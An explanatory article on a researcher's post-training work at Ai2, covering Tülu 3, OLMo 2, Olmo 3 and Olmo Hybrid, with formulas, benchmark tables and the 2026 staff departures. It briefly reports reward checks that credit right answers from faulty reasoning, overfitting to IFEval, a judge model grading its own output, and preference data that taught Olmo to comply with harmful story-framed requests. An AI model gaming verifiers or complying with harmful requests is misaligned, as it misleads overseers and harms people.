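The Tülu 3 team began with about 23 million prompts, most of them from public datasets. To fill gaps in maths, coding and precise instruction following, it had GPT-4o write new ones. Language models tend to repeat themselves, so each request included one of about 250,000 short descriptions of a person, such as a machine learning researcher, and asked for a prompt that reflected that person's point of view.

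The team then searched for test questions that had leaked into the training data. It counted a question as leaked if more than half of its tokens lay in eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training prompt. If a dataset overlapped with more than 2% of any test, the team removed either the matching examples or the whole dataset. One public maths dataset lost 11.3% of its examples this way.

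For supervised finetuning (SFT), the team first built a separate data mix for each skill, to see how high each score could go, and then combined and adjusted the mixes. The final mix had 939,344 prompts. Where a prompt had no good response, GPT-4o usually wrote one. Specialised data mattered, as it had in the Camels study. Without the maths data, the 8B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1.

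**DPO.** Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. To make the pairs, the team collected four responses per prompt from various models, including its own SFT model. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean became the preferred one, y_c, and a random lower-rated response became the rejected one, y_r. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of y_c relative to y_r. Tülu 3 uses a version that maximises

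log σ( (β/|y_c|) · log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − (β/|y_r|) · log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] ).

Here x is the prompt, π is the model in training, π_ref is the SFT model it started from, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Dividing by the lengths |y_c| and |y_r| counteracts the preference of people and models for long answers.

**RLVR.** Reinforcement learning normally needs a second model that estimates how good a response is. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a short program checks the answer instead. Training maximises the average of

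v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where v is 10 if the program confirms that response y is correct and 0 otherwise. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from the DPO model it started from, and β sets the penalty for moving.

Suppose the prompt is "Ana buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 5. How many are left?" The program takes the last number in the response and compares it with 31. If they match, the reward is 10. The final 8B model used a β of 0.05, so if the KL term for this response is 4, the total is 10 − 0.05 × 4 = 9.8. A response with the same KL term that ends in 29 would get −0.2. As with the spurious programs in Dasigi's work on semantic parsing, a response that reaches 31 by faulty reasoning gets the full reward.

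The training set had about 30,000 prompts. Half were maths problems, and half were requests with a condition that a program can check, such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs". Lambert and colleagues present RLVR as a new method, but they cite earlier work that had rewarded models for correct maths answers. They added the name, the extension to checkable instructions, and the use of the method as one stage of a general recipe.

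### Scores at each stage

The 405B model shows what each stage contributed:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tests, without safety | 76.3 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

The average rises steadily, but about four fifths of the increase from DPO comes from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the responses, and about the same share of the increase from RLVR comes from MATH, where DPO had made the model worse. The MATH gain is unsurprising, since at this size the team used only MATH's training problems for RLVR. The team stopped after 75 steps for lack of computing power, while the MATH score was still rising. The final average was 80.0, above the 78.1 of Meta's own Llama 3.1 405B Instruct and close to GPT-4o's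 80.5.

RLVR helped the smaller models less, raising the 8B model's average from 64.7 to 65.1 and leaving the 70B model's at 76.2. The 70B model finished ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (74.1) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct (72.8). The 8B model beat Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (62.9) but not Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct (66.5), which was far stronger on MATH. Lambert and colleagues write that Tülu 3 outperformed every other open-weight model in its size category, but their own figures for the smallest size contradict this.

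### Tests kept out of sight

Developers who check the same tests for months can end up with a training recipe that works well on those tests but on little else. The Tülu 3 team therefore split its tests into a development set, which guided its decisions, and an unseen set, whose scores it did not look at until the models were finished. Each skill except safety had tests in both sets.

The later stages also improved unseen scores on average. The 8B model's average over five unseen tests rose from 29.9 after SFT to 32.4 at the end. Results for individual skills were less encouraging. Between SFT and the final version, the 70B model gained 9.3 points on MATH but only 0.1 on DeepMind Mathematics, its unseen counterpart. Lambert and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to write answers in LaTeX, the typesetting language used in MATH, and that this hurt their scores on the other test.

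The clearest sign of overfitting is in instruction following. The development test, IFEval, uses 25 types of checkable condition. For the unseen set, the team wrote IFEval-OOD, which uses 52 different ones, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The final 8B model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on IFEval-OOD, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed a similar gap, with 80.6 and 26.1. The new conditions may be harder, so the gap alone does not prove overfitting.

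A separate experiment gives better evidence for Dasigi's public argument, made in November 2024, that synthetic data made to resemble a test risks overfitting to it. Part of the synthetic data written from descriptions of people had been designed around IFEval's 25 types of condition. When the team trained the 8B SFT model without the synthetic data, its IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6, while its IFEval-OOD score barely changed, from 17.6 to 18.0. From this data, the model had learned to follow those 25 types but almost nothing about following other precise instructions.

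Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct scored higher than Tülu 3 on the unseen tests, averaging 36.4 to 34.2 at the 8B size and 51.3 to 47.2 at 70B, although Tülu 3 had led at both sizes on the development tests. The comparison may be unfair to Tülu 3, because Meta could have used some of the unseen tests, which were public, while developing its models.

### HREF

One of the unseen tests became a separate paper, *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), with Dasigi as last author. The test has 4,258 instructions in 11 categories, from brainstorming to reasoning over numbers, each with a human-written reference response. A model's score is the share of instructions on which its response beats that of Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. Part of the test is kept private because questions from AlpacaEval, an older test of this kind, had turned up in public training data.

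To choose an automatic method for picking the better of two responses, the team collected four human judgments on each of 1,752 pairs. It measured how often each method agreed with the majority of three annotators, averaged over the four possible groups of three. The best judge was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which agreed 66.2% of the time when given only the two responses. Adding the human-written response helped in seven categories, but not in brainstorming or summarisation. For fact checking and questions without a source text, the much simpler method of choosing the response more similar to the human one worked best.

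Using the best method for each category raised agreement to 69.4%, above the 67.0% agreement between people. The 69.4% is probably a little high, because Lyu and colleagues chose the methods using the same judgments they used to measure agreement.

On AlpacaEval 2, Tülu 3 70B scored 49.8 and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 33.4, but on HREF Llama led 45.6 to 42.3. Lambert and colleagues attributed the reversal to the different kinds of instructions in the two tests. The choice of judge may also have contributed, since Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was the judge on HREF and so graded its own responses.

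## OLMo post-training and the role at Ai2, 2025–2026

Tülu 3 started from Meta's Llama models, whose training data Meta does not release, so outsiders could not fully separate the effects of the post-training recipe from those of Meta's own training. Ai2's OLMo models are fully open, with published training data, code, recipe and weights. From late 2024 Ai2 applied its post-training recipe to these models too.

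### OLMo 2

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The team kept the three stages of Tülu 3: supervised finetuning, DPO and RLVR. For the preference pairs, it collected responses from 20 models, this time only ones with permissive licences, and GPT-4o again judged them. The team could not reuse the learning rates from Llama 3.1 because OLMo 2 needed much higher ones.

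The largest changes were in RLVR. After a first round on maths problems and checkable instructions, the 13B model scored lower on the two main maths tests than an earlier development version. The team trained it again on the GSM8K training set alone, then on the MATH training set alone, which raised both scores.

For the 32B model the team also replaced the learning algorithm. The 7B and 13B models used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead compares several responses to the same prompt. In its standard form, a response with reward rᵢ gets the score

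Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the responses in the group. The OLMo 2 team sampled 16 per prompt. If 4 of the 16 are correct and each earns a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct response then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the former more likely and the latter less. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the reward gives the model nothing to learn from that prompt.

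The 32B model's results show what the recipe gained and lost:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | 61.7 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| MATH | 35.9 | 46.8 | 49.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.4 | 83.8 | 85.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 16.9 | 44.1 | 42.8 |
| Safety | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.9 |

RLVR improved the skills it trained, but the safety score fell six points, which offset those gains in the average score. Safety fell at both later stages in every size of OLMo 2, including the 1B model.

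Walsh and colleagues list Dasigi as one of 13 people who worked on instruct model development, which includes training and data curation. That is closer to model building than his Tülu 3 credit, which was mainly for evaluation. But the list is alphabetical and gives only each person's primary role, with no details of their individual work. Walsh and colleagues do not mark Dasigi as a core contributor.

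### Olmo 3

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, with base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) splits post-training into three branches. Olmo 3 Think writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly and can call outside tools. Olmo 3 RL-Zero skips the first two stages of post-training and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so that researchers can study how its training data affects the result.

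The Think branch kept the order of SFT, DPO and RLVR but changed the content of each. The SFT examples now contain long reasoning traces. The DPO preference pairs follow Delta Learning, which relies on the difference in quality between two responses more than on how good the better one is. RLVR, which had covered maths and precise instructions, now includes code and general chat, where a program often cannot determine whether an answer is right. Changes to the training software made reinforcement learning about four times faster.

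The team used that speed to train for longer. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, the team continued the 32B model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result in December as Olmo 3.1 Think. The extra training added more than 5 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and more than 20 on IFBench, a test of following unfamiliar instructions.

| Test | OLMo 2 32B Instruct | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
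|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10.6 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFEval | 85.8 | 93.8 | 86.5 |
| IFBench | 36.4 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 37.2 | 30.9 | 30.7 |

The gains in maths and programming are very large, though factual recall got worse. Not all of the gains are due to post-training, because Olmo 3 also has a new base model, whose later training included instructions and reasoning traces.

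*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, a July 2025 paper by Valentina Pyatkin, Dasigi and others, introduced IFBench, which tests models on 58 new kinds of checkable condition. The paper also describes training models with RLVR on a wider range of conditions than before, and continues Tülu 3's work on overfitting to IFEval. Qwen 3's results show why a second test was useful. The model scores close to or above OLMo 2 Instruct on both tests, but 49 points lower on IFBench than on IFEval.

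Ettinger and colleagues mark Dasigi as a core contributor to Olmo 3, along with about 30 others. This is a stronger credit than the one he received for OLMo 2, but it alone does not show that he led the work or which parts he did.

### Choosing data from millions of examples

Dasigi's role is easier to see in smaller studies. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (March 2025), Hamish Ivison and three colleagues, with Dasigi as last author, again studied which examples from a large pool are worth training on, the question behind their 2022 work on cross-task nearest neighbours.

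Researchers had usually tested selection methods by picking about 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 to 200,000. Developers of real assistants choose from millions. Ivison and colleagues therefore selected up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million and tested the resulting models on seven varied tasks. They compared random selection with several kinds of method:

- Perplexity methods score an example by how well a language model predicts its text.
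- Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) measures how much the instruction helps a model predict the response.
- LESS, a gradient method, estimates whether training on an example would move the model in the direction that the target task requires.
- Embedding methods choose examples whose numerical representations resemble those of the target task.

The winner was an embedding method called RDS+. It runs each example through a language model and averages the model's internal states, giving more weight to later tokens:

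e = Σ i · hᵢ / Σ i

Here hᵢ is the state at token i. Later states get more weight because a language model processes text from left to right, so only they reflect most of the text. The method computes the same average for a small set of examples from the target task and selects the pool examples closest to them.

RDS+ beat the more complex methods in every setting while using less computing power. Many of the others did worse than random selection, and some got worse when given a larger pool, which is a serious defect because selection is meant to exploit large pools.

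The study gives stronger evidence that RDS+ performed best than it does for why. The clearest advantage of RDS+ is that it needs less compute, because it processes each example only once, while a gradient method must also calculate how the example would change the model. Perplexity and IFD ignore the target task, so they rank the pool the same way whether the developer wants a model that is better at programming or at translation. A larger pool also contains more odd examples that happen to get extreme scores, which may explain why some methods did worse as the pool grew. Selecting data by its similarity to real target examples partly protects against both problems, but the developer must have such examples.

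### Human or AI judges

*Hybrid Preferences*, which Lester James V. Miranda and colleagues first posted in October 2024 and published at a 2025 conference, again has Dasigi as last author. The judgments used in preference tuning can come from people, whose judgments are expensive and uneven in quality, or from a language model, whose judgments are cheap but have biases of their own. Miranda and colleagues asked which examples should go to people when a developer cannot afford to send them all.

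Their system, HyPER, does not simply send the hardest-looking examples to people. It tries to predict how well a reward model, meaning a model that scores responses, would perform after training on a given mixture of human and AI judgments:

1. Collect both kinds of judgment for the same examples. The team built MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 such examples, for this purpose.
2. Form many mixtures by taking the human judgment for some examples and the AI judgment for the rest. Train a reward model on each mixture and measure its performance.
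3. Train a predictor that estimates this performance from the features of the examples assigned to people, such as their subject or complexity.
4. For a new dataset, choose the assignment with the highest predicted performance.

If z records which examples go to people, φ(z) describes the features of that group and f is the predictor, the last step chooses

z* = argmax f(φ(z)).

Reward models trained on the chosen mixture scored 7–13% better on RewardBench, a test for such models, than those trained on only human or only AI judgments. When reward models were used to pick the best of several responses from a language model, the mixture gave a 2–3% improvement. The predictor worked on datasets it had not seen. Human judgments helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns.

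The result therefore goes against both the idea that human judgment is always better and the idea that AI judgment can replace it. The first two steps are expensive, though, so the savings depend on reusing the predictor. OLMo 2 did not use this routing and relied on GPT-4o alone to judge its preference pairs.

### Research agents and Olmo Hybrid

DR Tulu, released in November 2025, is an 8-billion-parameter model that searches for sources and writes long answers. It was trained by reinforcement learning, using grading criteria that changed as it found new information. Dasigi's Hugging Face profile lists the DR Tulu paper among his works. Ai2 released a successor, DR Tulu 2, on 1 December 2026. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* carries only the institute's name, so it does not show whether Dasigi took part.

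His most specific recent credit is for Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model. An ordinary transformer uses information from earlier tokens through attention, a mechanism that needs more memory as the text grows. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers with recurrent ones, whose memory stays the same size. The base model matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens.

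Dasigi generated the data used to train the reasoning version to use tools, and helped with the logistics of the release. The team took prompts from Olmo 3 Instruct and added reasoning to them. They reused DR Tulu's reasoning for web searches and had GPT-4.1 write the rest. Merrill and colleagues credit Nathan Lambert with leading the post-training.

That post-training partly tested how well the recipe transfers. The team gave Olmo Hybrid the same final instruction and preference data as Olmo 3 7B and stopped after DPO. Although Olmo Hybrid started from a better base model, it did not beat Olmo 3 at every task. It led on MMLU, with 73.6 against 69.1, but scored only 10.2 on AIME 2025 against Olmo 3's 20.4. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the data needs adapting to the new architecture, but scores also depended heavily on software settings, so the cause remains unclear. They did not study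 the effect on safety.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

Ai2 published every stage of Olmo 3's training recipe, which let outsiders find mistakes in it. In September 2026, Ai2 reported that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, had found some in Dolci, the model's post-training data. Preference tuning had improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more likely to carry out harmful requests, for example when someone presented them as part of a story.

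Goodfire traced part of this change to individual preference pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. DPO on such pairs trains the model to comply. A judge that rewards helpfulness could easily produce pairs like these.

Goodfire's method, predictive data debugging, estimates before full training which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen. Goodfire could then change the suspect data, retrain and compare the result with Ai2's official model. The method also found that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters kill the fish in a pond by passing gas, a change that researchers would be unlikely to test for.

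With only the finished weights, Goodfire could have measured the increase in harmful compliance but not looked up the pairs behind it. Its use of the intermediate models and individual pairs is a concrete example of the benefit of releasing them, though Ai2 has an interest in advertising that benefit. Nothing connects Dasigi personally with the faulty examples.

### Job title and the 2026 departures

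Dasigi's 2025 Underline profile gives his title as senior research scientist and lists his interests as data curation, learning algorithms and evaluation in post-training. His Bluesky profile lists "OLMo post-training". Nathan Lambert held the title of post-training lead, which appears in his Simon & Schuster author biography, until he left Ai2 in 2026. No known source gives Dasigi that title. Dasigi also supervised younger researchers, including Morrison, first author on *Merge to Learn*, who names him and Jesse Dodge as advisers.

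Ai2 lost much of the OLMo leadership that spring. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, announced his departure in March. The Decoder reported that Farhadi, OLMo leader Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna were joining Microsoft's Superintelligence team while keeping their university posts. In May GeekWire reported that at least ten former Ai2 staff were at Microsoft, including former chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht and researchers Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski.

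Dasigi is not on the list, but this does not prove that he stayed, because GeekWire wrote of "at least" ten people and he could have left for somewhere else. The latest dated evidence of his affiliation is the Olmo Hybrid paper, which lists him at Ai2. LLMpeople's *Olmo Hybrid* page dates the paper to 3 April 2026. This evidence is limited, because an affiliation on a paper often reflects where someone did the work. The same paper lists Hajishirzi, Soldaini, Lo, Groeneveld and Walsh at Ai2, and all five were at Microsoft by the time of GeekWire's report. Dasigi was probably at Ai2 in early 2026, but his position at the end of the year is uncertain.

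### Whether fully open recipes can keep up

When he left Ai2, Lambert wrote on Interconnects that fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and losing ground. He pointed to how quickly other laboratories were improving their models with newer methods, such as training on tasks that require many steps and tools. He also admitted that Ai2 had reacted too slowly to reasoning models and had wanted to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025, months before it came out. After that release, he never got another large post-training project under way.

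Ai2 told GeekWire that it had seen "a small number of departures" and that its mission was unchanged. As evidence, it cited a new computing cluster, part of a $152 million project funded by the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) says the institute plans further work on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and introduces Iz Beltagy, a returning member of the original team, as research lead for Olmo.

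These statements do not really contradict Lambert, who expected Ai2 to have plenty of resources for useful research. An institute can keep publishing good recipes while the gap to larger laboratories grows. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, gave a reason to expect the gap to grow, saying it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Ai2's main funder had also begun to pay for individual proposals instead of providing an overall annual budget.

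The 4-billion-parameter DR Tulu 2 model set a new best result among open research agents on nine of ten tests. Its team replaced live web searches during training with a stored collection of pages, which in one comparison cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52. Ai2 released the training system along with the model. This is strong evidence that the institute can still produce a competitive, complete open recipe for a specialised task, but it doesn't show how far Ai2's general-purpose models have fallen behind.
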